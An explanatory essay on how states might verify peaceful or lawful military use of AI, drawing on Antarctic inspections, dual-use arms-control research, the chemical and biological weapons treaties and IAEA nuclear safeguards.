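# Verifying the Peaceful Use of AI: Inspections, Weapons Reviews and the Separation of Civilian from Military Systems

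## What peaceful use means and what checking it involves

Verifying the peaceful use of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether states, companies and armed forces keep their promises about AI and war. Some of these promises would keep AI out of military hands, or at least keep a particular civilian product out of weapons. Others allow AI weapons on certain conditions, such as a legal review or a person in charge of each attack. No treaty yet confines AI to peaceful use. For years, diplomats discussing military AI focused almost entirely on autonomous weapons, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole only in December 2024 (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2025). Most experience in checking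 such promises comes from older arms control.

Suppose a farm-services company trains an image-recognition model on drone photographs to sort fields into healthy crop, blight and weeds, and to mark tractors so that the drone avoids them. An army obtains the model, trains it a little further on labelled pictures of armoured vehicles, and installs it on a drone that attacks whatever the model marks. This example is invented but plausible. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes farming and photography drones with software that navigates and tracks people and objects, features that states and armed groups have been quick to exploit in combat. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes any use of its products as weapons, but combatants in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale.

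An inspector could not tell the two systems apart by reading the model files. Both files have the same size and structure, and each contains millions of numbers that nobody can interpret as "blight" or "tank". If the army only wants to find trucks, the tractor label may be enough, and then the files are identical. The systems differ in the pictures used for the extra training, the software that receives the output (a farmer's map in one case, a guidance system in the other), and what people do next. Arms-control specialists call a technology with both civilian and military applications dual-use, and here the two applications can share every component except the last few.

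### The parts of an AI system

A current AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Developers find the weights by training the model. They repeatedly run examples through it, measure how wrong each answer is and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The processing this takes, called compute, is done on specialised chips. Running a trained model, called inference, applies the weights to a new photograph or question without changing them.

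Training and running a model can look very different from outside. Training a leading general-purpose model occupies thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months, while a small image model runs on one chip that fits inside a drone. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples for a narrower job, usually needs far less compute than the original training, though Boulanin and colleagues note that the resources needed to repurpose a model vary with its training data and with whether it is generative. The step that turns the crop model into a weapon component is therefore likely to be one of the hardest to notice in the model's history.

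An inspector could in principle examine any of these parts, but they would give her quite different evidence. She can count chips, but the same chip can process images of wheat or tanks. Training data reveal purpose more plainly, since a crop model would rarely need labelled photographs of armoured vehicles, but the owner can delete the data. With access to the weights, she can feed the model her own pictures and see what it recognises. This shows what the model can do, but not how anyone uses it. The surrounding software shows where the output goes and is probably the best single piece of evidence in the crop case, though an operator can replace it after she leaves. Logs of use come closest to recording actual behaviour, but the operator keeps them, and a model that runs on a user's own machine may leave none.

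### Two readings of "peaceful"

International lawyers read "peaceful" in two ways, so even a complete set of logs would not settle whether a use was peaceful. The stricter reading is "non-military", while the looser one is "non-aggressive", which allows military use that complies with the UN Charter. The Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states but preserves the right of self-defence. An army that flies the converted crop drone against an invader is therefore using it peacefully only under the looser reading.

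*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), in the United Nations Treaty Series, states the non-military reading most clearly. Article I reserves the continent for "peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The same article allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. The presence of a soldier or a military aircraft therefore does not by itself show a breach, because compliance depends on what they are there to do.

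The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets stricter limits on the Moon and other celestial bodies than on orbit. Article IV, quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, reserves celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and bans bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel to do scientific research. In orbit, it prohibits only the stationing of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. *Peaceful Purposes*, a commentary from the International Institute of Space Law, points out that the drafters used the phrase in the preamble to cover all of space, but only once in the binding text. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, therefore concludes that there is no general legal duty to use outer space solely for peaceful purposes.

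The treaty does not define "peaceful." The United States took it to mean non-aggressive from early on, while the Soviet Union argued at first that it meant non-military. The American reading has since become the most widespread, and China and India are among the states that openly hold it. The main objection, recorded by IISL, is that general international law already restrains aggression, so if "peaceful" adds nothing further, it is hard to see why the drafters gave it a special place in space law. This seems a strong argument about the text, at least for the Moon, where the list of banned activities would make little sense if "peaceful" meant only non-aggressive. In orbit, state practice has followed the American reading, and military satellites have operated there for decades.

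Whether "peaceful" means non-military or non-aggressive determines what an inspector has to check. Under a non-military rule, she looks for weapons, military customers and military tasks, which are matters of fact even when the facts are hard to get. Under a non-aggressive rule, she must judge whether some use of force is lawful. Examining a chip or a model could not settle that question, and the states concerned will usually disagree about it.

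The term "military" is also ambiguous. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that states define the military domain differently. In some countries the armed forces police the streets, guard borders, fight organised crime and bring relief after disasters, while others confine them to the battlefield. A model that helps army engineers find flood survivors would break a rule against military users but not one against military purposes. If a promise of peaceful use doesn't specify which it prohibits, two honest inspectors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

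### Monitoring, inspection and verification in Antarctica

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Monitoring is collecting that evidence by any means, and inspection is collecting it on site. The Antarctic Treaty provides for all three. Under Article VII, each party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. Parties with a vote in the treaty's meetings may observe from the air and send inspectors, who have free access at any time to all stations, installations and equipment. The inspectors are nationals of the state that sends them and report to the other parties. There is no neutral inspectorate, so in practice each government judges the evidence for itself.

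States have used these rights steadily. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, put the total at 60 inspections by early 2024. Its author, William Muntean, led an American team in 2020 that visited South Korean and Italian stations and a Chinese one under construction. Washington had circulated the inspectors' names two months or so beforehand without saying where they would go, and the stations had roughly 36 hours' warning. The team had access to every part of each station. It found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. It did find military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty permits, and it reported no violations. In January 2026 American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations without announcement, according to Muntean (2026), in *The United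 States Staying the Course in Antarctica*. (He calls this the sixteenth American inspection, having counted seventeen two years earlier, so the totals are approximate.)

Reporting has gone less well. Only 10 of the 29 voting parties filed their annual report in all ten years that CSIS reviewed, China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, and almost no party supplied the required information on military personnel and equipment. At their May 2026 meeting in Japan, the parties adopted a resolution urging governments to redouble their efforts, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Declarations like these annual reports matter because an inspector without one can describe what she sees but has nothing to compare it with.

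Dual-use equipment poses a more basic problem for inspectors. The Conversation's *Australia wants to install military technology in Antarctica* explains that the Antarctic Treaty regulates acts and barely covers technology, so a station may run dual-use equipment in support of science. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, relays assessments that four Chinese stations can serve as reference points for the BeiDou satellite navigation network, and that a ground station at a fifth might collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. An inspector can photograph the antenna but can't tell from its appearance whose signals it receives or who reads them. The Strategist's *Is Antarctica demilitarised?* adds that much Antarctic research now has military applications, and leaves open the question of when such research stops being peaceful.

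This is the crop-model problem in hardware, and it arises even under some of the most generous access rights in arms control. Those rights are unusually easy to grant because no state keeps its industry or main forces in Antarctica, so a visit reveals little. AI, by contrast, is spreading through whole economies and armed forces, and an inspector in a data centre might learn a great deal beyond what the rule entitles her to know.

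### Five claims that someone might verify

Promises about AI and war contain at least five different claims, and evidence that would settle one of them can be worthless for another.

The broadest claim is that a system has no military use. If "use" covers everything that anyone could do with the system, hardly any capable model qualifies, as the tractor label shows. If it covers only what people actually do, a checker has to account for every copy and every user, which requires customer records, contracts, logs, and a way to find undeclared copies. If "peaceful" means non-military, a single log entry from an artillery unit would disprove the claim, but no number of entries showing civilian use would prove it.

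A narrower claim is that nobody has diverted a civilian system to military use. Checking this requires a declared initial inventory of chips, models and users to compare with later counts. Nuclear safeguards apply this method to uranium and plutonium, where missing material shows up as a gap in the accounts. The method works fairly well for chips but not for model weights, because a person can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Evidence that weights were diverted would have to come from records of who had access to them, traces of unexplained fine-tuning, or a copy found in a captured weapon.

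An agreement might instead allow a civilian system up to a certain level of capability, and the claim to verify would be that nobody has upgraded it past that limit. This requires a defined limit, a test that measures how far the system is from it, and repeated testing, since fine-tuning or better surrounding software can make a model more capable after it has passed. Uranium is weapon-grade when enriched to about 90 per cent, which a laboratory can measure in a sample. The proposed equivalents for AI, such as a ceiling on training compute or on test scores, are disputed, and what they measure is less directly tied to a weapon.

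If the owner admits that a system is a weapon, there is no claim of non-military use to check. The remaining check may be whether the state has carried out the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of parties that develop or acquire new weapons. The state could show that a review took place by producing a signed certificate, but to show that the review was sound, it would have to disclose the tests and assumptions behind it and demonstrate that the version in the field is the one its lawyers examined. Matching the versions is harder for software, which changes with every update, than for a rifle.

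To check a claim that a human controls the use of force, an inspector has to examine how people work more than the equipment they use. A decision-support system recommends targets to a person who decides. An inspector can confirm that the screen has an approval button, but to find out whether operators exercise any judgement before pressing it, she would need to know how long they took, what information they had and how often they refused. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. For these systems, she would need to know what limits the commander set beforehand on area, duration and type of target, and whether anyone could still call off the attack. A peacetime demonstration can show some of this, but the records that would be most useful are created only in combat, and the side that fought holds them.

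### The rules of war

Claims about lawful review and human control presuppose the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, which binds every side regardless of who started the war, so a non-aggressive use can still be unlawful. Three rules of this law bear most on AI. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

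All of these depend on circumstances. Suppose the converted crop model mistakes a tractor for an armoured car once in fifty times. The error may never matter over an empty desert, but it could make the same weapon unlawful to use over farmland at harvest. Besides the test score, an investigator therefore needs to know where commanders sent the weapon, what they knew and what alternatives they had. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that AI systems are opaque and tend to adapt and behave differently in different settings, which may at times hinder effective investigation of alleged violations. For example, an investigator may establish that the drone struck a tractor but not why the model marked it.

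## When civilian and military technology can be told apart

A government that wants an arms agreement usually has to let its rival see enough to be confident that nobody is cheating, but some of what the rival sees may help it in a war. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how far the technology itself determines whether governments can accept this risk. It compares the weapons that states have used since the Industrial Revolution and concludes that AI has the properties that have made arms control fail before.

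### Detecting cheating without disclosing secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, had already put the problem into a mathematical model. One state might secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period the arming state can pay a cost k to invest in new weapons, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors have access than when the monitor relies on spies and satellites. The arming state will keep the agreement if

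δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it first. δ is a number slightly below one that discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state expects to lose, either because its new weapons appear or because monitoring catches the attempt. The right side is what it expects to gain from cheating.

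To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let δ be 0.95, S be 2, G be 5 and k be 0.1. If each attempt to arm has a one-in-ten chance of success, the monitor needs to catch about 11 per cent of failed attempts. If that chance doubles and nothing else changes, the required share rises to about 31 per cent. The monitor therefore has to watch a technology much more closely if a state can quickly turn it into a weapon, as with a civilian model that an army can fine-tune in a short time.

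The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the monitor may learn so much about the other side's forces from inspections that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the agreement. The arming state can foresee this and will refuse that much access, so a deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would then always be available, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors would also see other military secrets.

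Iraq in the 1990s illustrates this. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them later. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not distinguish this obstruction from an attempt to hide weapons programmes, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

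How severe the trade-off is depends on which activity an agreement restricts. The plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are large, slow and few. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space and time, and a government could do it at any of many military bases and pass it off as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore have to see far more to verify a ban on making bombs than a ban on producing the material. Fine-tuning the crop model is the equivalent of making the bomb, and an army could do it in almost any building.

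In the model, the monitor sometimes misses a violation but never reports one that did not happen. Leaving out false alarms matters a great deal for AI, because they are likely to be common with dual-use technology. If an inspector finds a vehicle-recognition model on an army laptop, it may be part of a weapon or a tool for managing a car park. An agreement that punished every suspicious finding would soon punish states that had complied with it.

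### What makes a technology hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe analyze the dual-use problem in terms of two properties. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell whether a state uses a technology for military or civilian purposes, determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how much sensitive information an inspection reveals.

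They judge distinguishability by four attributes. The first is physical properties: a battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no merchant vessel carries, whereas many biological agents are microscopic. The second is the development process, meaning whether the military version needs different equipment and methods or comes off the same production line. The third is doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how people use the finished product, such as on a launch pad with a gantry or in a buried silo. The fourth is the speed of conversion from civilian to military use, since a slow conversion gives other states time to notice. The crop model is hard to distinguish from a military one by any of these attributes except deployment. A drone carrying a warhead looks different from one carrying a spray tank, but that difference is in the drone rather than the model.

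Integration has two attributes. Pervasiveness is the range of tasks a technology performs. Marginal cost is the price of each additional unit, and it matters because cheap technologies spread. Inspecting a widely used technology is likely to bring inspectors close to other sensitive information. A visit to a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't building armed drones could reveal how many military drones the country could produce in wartime, where to bomb the production line, and how the company makes its batteries. Nuclear technology is dangerous but has few uses, so a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

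The table gives the prediction for each of the four combinations of the two properties, along with the cases that Vaynman and Volpe assign to it. They call the last combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

| Type of technology | Expected obstacle | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little that comes from the technology | Long-range rockets from 1970; satellites until 1970 | Limits on missiles; the Outer Space Treaty |
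| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Detection needs intrusive inspection, but states can tolerate it | Nuclear and chemical technology; biotechnology until 1953; long-range rockets until 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on the rest |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Inspections give away secrets, but less inspection is necessary | Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
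| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Detection needs inspections that give away too much | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology from 1953; satellites from 1970 | No agreement except the Biological Weapons Convention |

The data set covers 24 technologies and 29 episodes, because a few technologies changed type over time and count more than once. To find the technologies, the authors searched existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They included only weapons, such as explosives, and platforms that carry weapons, such as ships. They left out components, technologies that enable or improve a weapon, support systems such as railways, and means of production.

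The sixteen cases of distinguishable but widely used technology show how governments manage with little inspection. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and other warships without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe needed inspectors, since tanks and combat aircraft are small and mobile, but its drafters limited when and where the inspectors could go.

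This evidence has weaknesses. The authors coded the cases themselves. For two of the four types, they predict only "modest" prospects for agreement, a prediction consistent with either a treaty or a failed negotiation. They count both the collapse of missile talks in the 1960s and the success of the chemical treaty in the 1990s as strong support for the same hypothesis. The more persuasive cases are those in which a technology changed type while the same two governments were negotiating.

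### Missiles and satellites

The first space rockets were modified missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on an R-7 intercontinental missile, and the United States put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on Atlas missiles. Both countries tested military and civilian rockets at the same sites and fired them from similar pads above ground. A 1962 American intelligence estimate reported that analysts had found the main Soviet space facilities, but that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites.

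In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The plan left civilian space launches unlimited, so American officials needed a way to stop the Soviet Union from stockpiling space boosters and later converting them to missiles. They asked for declarations of all factories making missiles or boosters, advance notice of production plans and launches, inspection of each space vehicle before it flew, and the purpose of each booster. The Soviet government rejected the inspections and the talks failed.

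In 1971, American analysts could easily tell missiles from space rockets. Missiles had moved into hardened silos or onto mobile launchers, and tended to use solid fuel so that crews could fire them at short notice. Space rockets had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel, and stood for days on well-known pads among gantries and fuel trucks. The United States stopped demanding inspections. It agreed limits on missiles with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of 1972 and 1979, and each side verified them with its own satellites and other intelligence.

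Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman had earlier credited better surveillance, which let each side watch the other without its cooperation. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate cited physical differences between the rockets, not better cameras, as the grounds for confidence. That is a fair point, but visible differences are useful only to someone who can see them, and the rockets became easier to tell apart in the same decade that surveillance improved. Politics also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so it had reason to refuse a freeze whatever the inspection terms. American officials also worried that inspections of re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead, would expose their own designs. They privately concluded that such inspections would not serve American interests,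 and might not have carried out their own proposal.

Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s they looked and behaved differently, and American officials thought their own intelligence gathering was enough to check the Outer Space Treaty's ban on orbiting nuclear weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but could not devise a way for Moscow to verify that the Shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that the disclosures from cooperative inspection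 could create "an unacceptable risk".

This comparison seems to me the best evidence in the study, though it is only one pair of cases. In June 1979 the same two governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, so bad relations alone cannot explain the difference. Civilian and military technology can also become harder to tell apart again. Iran has launched satellites from mobile launchers and tested solid-fuelled rockets for both satellites and missiles, which makes its space programme look more like a missile programme.

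### Weapons defined by purpose

Chemical weapons show that states can inspect a technology even when they can't tell its civilian and military uses apart from outside. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, and a plant that makes pesticides or plastics may own most of the equipment for making poison gas. Banning this equipment would therefore ban much of the chemical industry.

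The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine that is lawful at a waterworks becomes a weapon when someone loads it into an artillery shell. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test for microbes and toxins. Such a definition covers substances that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors must judge intention, and quantity is often their best clue. A few grams of a nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, but several tonnes are far too much for that. Inspectors have no comparable clue for AI weights, because one copy can serve any number of drones.

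The chemical treaty makes the judgement easier by listing the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some commercial uses but that a state could divert to weapons. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene. States declare their relevant plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. The rules are stricter for the more dangerous schedules.

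Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including undeclared sites. The host cannot refuse, though the organisation's executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. The host may use managed access, which lets it lock documents in safes, cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. A host with a secret missile-fuel laboratory can therefore keep the fuel secret while showing that it is not making nerve gas. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, however, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government determined to hide something.

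Biological weapons have no equivalent inspectorate, though a state that suspects cheating can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council. One reason there is no inspectorate is that living agents replicate, as Harris (2019) points out in *Dual Use Threats*. A small seed stock can later produce a large amount, so an inventory proves as little as it does for model weights. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the negotiators also left verification out deliberately, because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, saw little military value in them, and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. But Moscow went on to invest heavily in a secret programme. Later negotiations over a verification protocol collapsed at the start of the 2000s, with the biotechnology industry strongly opposed.

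The contrast between the treaties is hard to explain with the theory. Vaynman and Volpe code chemical and modern biological technology identically, as hard to distinguish, little used as weapons within armed forces, and very widely used in the economy. Yet they place chemicals among the cases where inspection is tolerable and biology in the dead zone. They explain that the chemical industry was mature, had fewer secrets to protect and was already used to government inspectors, while biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. This is plausible, but it comes from the history of the two negotiations rather than the codes, so the theory could not have predicted the difference. The explanation also fits the later failure better than the original treaty, since genetic engineering took off only in 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature.

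The chemical case is moderately encouraging for AI. A technology used throughout the economy can still be inspected if its owners are used to regulation and have procedures for hiding information that is irrelevant to the inspection. Today's leading AI companies look more like the biotechnology firms, because their secrets are valuable and recent, though that could change as the industry ages.

### Whether the evidence reaches AI

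Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, and any sign of a system's end use to be in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. They also expect AI to spread through so many weapons and products that states would refuse this access for fear of exposing the others. They write that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

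Their own rules make this a large step, because the data set excludes technologies that only enable other weapons, and they describe AI as that kind of technology. An appendix gives sample codes for some excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, and both are coded as hard to distinguish and widely used. The authors still left such cases out of the count, because states had seldom had much reason to limit them and the lack of treaties would have made the theory look stronger than it is. The same caution should apply to AI as a whole. It may well belong in the dead zone, but the data include no case in which states seriously wanted to restrict a general-purpose technology.

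The appendix describes one attempt to separate civilian from military machinery, but treats it separately because the victors imposed it. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in some 7,000 German factories were for general use and which were specially for making arms. Many could do both, and one firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The Allies left much of the machine-tool industry in place and made repeated surprise visits to check that nobody had converted it to arms production. Germany could not refuse because it had lost the war. It is hard to imagine a major power voluntarily accepting the same regime for its data centres.

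The data include cyber weapons and modern drones, which states have not agreed to limit, as well as ships, aircraft and missiles, which they have. Putting AI into a cruise missile does not make the missile harder to recognise or count, so a cap on numbers could work much as it did before. A rule that allowed the missile but banned software that picks its own targets would be harder to verify, because inspectors could not see the software from outside and an update could install it after they had left. Whether AI arms control is possible therefore depends heavily on what the agreement restricts.

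Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capability. States would agree not to use AI in certain ways and would watch for the effects of violations, without examining anyone's models. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and had no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe admit that other states could respond to a violation only after it had caused harm.

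Poison gas leaves recognisable injuries, but the wreckage of a drone strike may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. A rule against certain effects, such as attacks on hospitals or interference with nuclear command systems, would therefore be easier to monitor than a rule against letting AI cause them. But monitoring compliance with such a rule would not show whether a civilian system has stayed civilian.

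### The charge of a category error

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the whole enterprise. In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. AI, they say, is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the inputs to it: chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change in inventory. (A closing note discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, with the authors editing.)

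This is right about models, and it matches Vaynman and Volpe's view. It is less clear who makes the error. Dodge and Hochberg attribute it to the American and Chinese policy statements of July 2025, but by their own description the United States was promising to win an economic and technological race, and China was proposing cooperation and a new international organisation. Neither statement amounts to a plan to count and cap AI systems.

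Their remedy also weakens the claim that nothing can be counted. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and they call hardware the most visible input. A government that enforces such a ban has to know how many chips a seller shipped and where they went. If it can, treaty inspectors could use some of the same records. Data centres are also at least partly observable from outside. Vaynman and Volpe count export-control groups such as the Missile Technology Control Regime as arms control, because the members accept limits on what they may sell.

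This reply has limits, because counting chips does not show what they are used for. Chips are also hard to track. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese entities have sought access to such chips through cloud services. But a treaty need not cover all of AI. It could cap large stocks of chips, or numbers of a recognisable weapon, without restricting the models.

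Dodge and Hochberg's stronger argument, which has little to do with categories, is that China would sign an agreement, ignore it and benefit while law-abiding countries complied. They recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Detection is useless without the will to respond, and that is a real objection to all arms control, even of weapons that are easy to count. But it does not show that verification is impossible, and if there is to be a treaty, the cheating they predict is a reason to want verification.

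### Fewer verified agreements

States have made few agreements with serious verification in recent decades, even for older technologies. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 in an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

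These numbers are rough because they come from a two-day research event and the categories are loose. The authors define verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but their examples include SALT, which had no inspectors, and American-Soviet treaties under which each side inspected the other. The drop after the 1990s is large enough that more precise definitions would probably not remove it.

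*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same event, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty, scored highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the study attributes to politics. It also notes that the highest scores mostly went to agreements between two rivals with equal power to demand inspections. The scores need to be read with care, because the Antarctic Treaty, whose inspectors may enter any station at any time, scored 17.35, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

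Technology alone cannot explain the decline. Long-range missiles are about the easiest dual-use technology to distinguish, and they had not become much harder to recognise when New START lapsed. Vaynman's explanation, in a 2026 book, is domestic politics. She argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or by social unrest can make rivals willing to sign agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If she is right, a verifiable AI agreement might have to wait for a political change of this kind, which nobody could predict from the properties of chips or models.

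## Nuclear safeguards and the line at weapon grade

Outside inspectors have monitored nuclear energy for longer than any other dual-use technology. Vaynman and Volpe class it as a technology for which governments can tolerate intrusive inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does most of this monitoring through a set of checks called safeguards. According to the IAEA's bulletin, about 275 inspectors regularly visit sites, and safeguards cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

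"Peaceful" has a third meaning here, "non-explosive". The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, point out that the treaty still allows these members non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors. The IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, were stricter and excluded any military purpose. Under the NPT rule, inspectors do not have to judge whether a war is lawful, but the rule leaves a gap because a state may remove material from routine safeguards to fuel a submarine.

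### From declaration to conclusion

The state first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant. Inspectors check that each plant matches its declared design, then divide it into areas and choose points where they can measure whatever enters or leaves.

For each area, the operator keeps accounts much as a shop does for its stock. At the end of a period, the accounts give

MUF = (B + I − O) − E

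where B is the opening inventory, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is what the operator actually finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 400 kg, receives 100, ships 90 and finds 402, then 8 kg are missing.

In a store of intact fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Accounting alone could not reveal a small theft from such a plant.

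Inspectors also have to check that the accounts are true. The IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2022 lists ways to hide a diversion, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the day of the visit. Inspectors therefore count items, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They don't have to test every item. If 10 of 100 assemblies are dummies, testing 7 at random gives a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one, and testing 20 raises the chance to about 90 per cent.

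Seals and cameras preserve the results between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have kept recording, inspectors can rely on earlier measurements, and they call this "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

Environmental samples can reveal activities that the operator left out of its accounts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any microscopic particles it finds. In early 2023, samples from Iran's Fordow plant contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the enrichment level.

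All of this can show that a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is. Whether the declaration is complete is a separate question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors concentrated on what Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can also request access to other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting.

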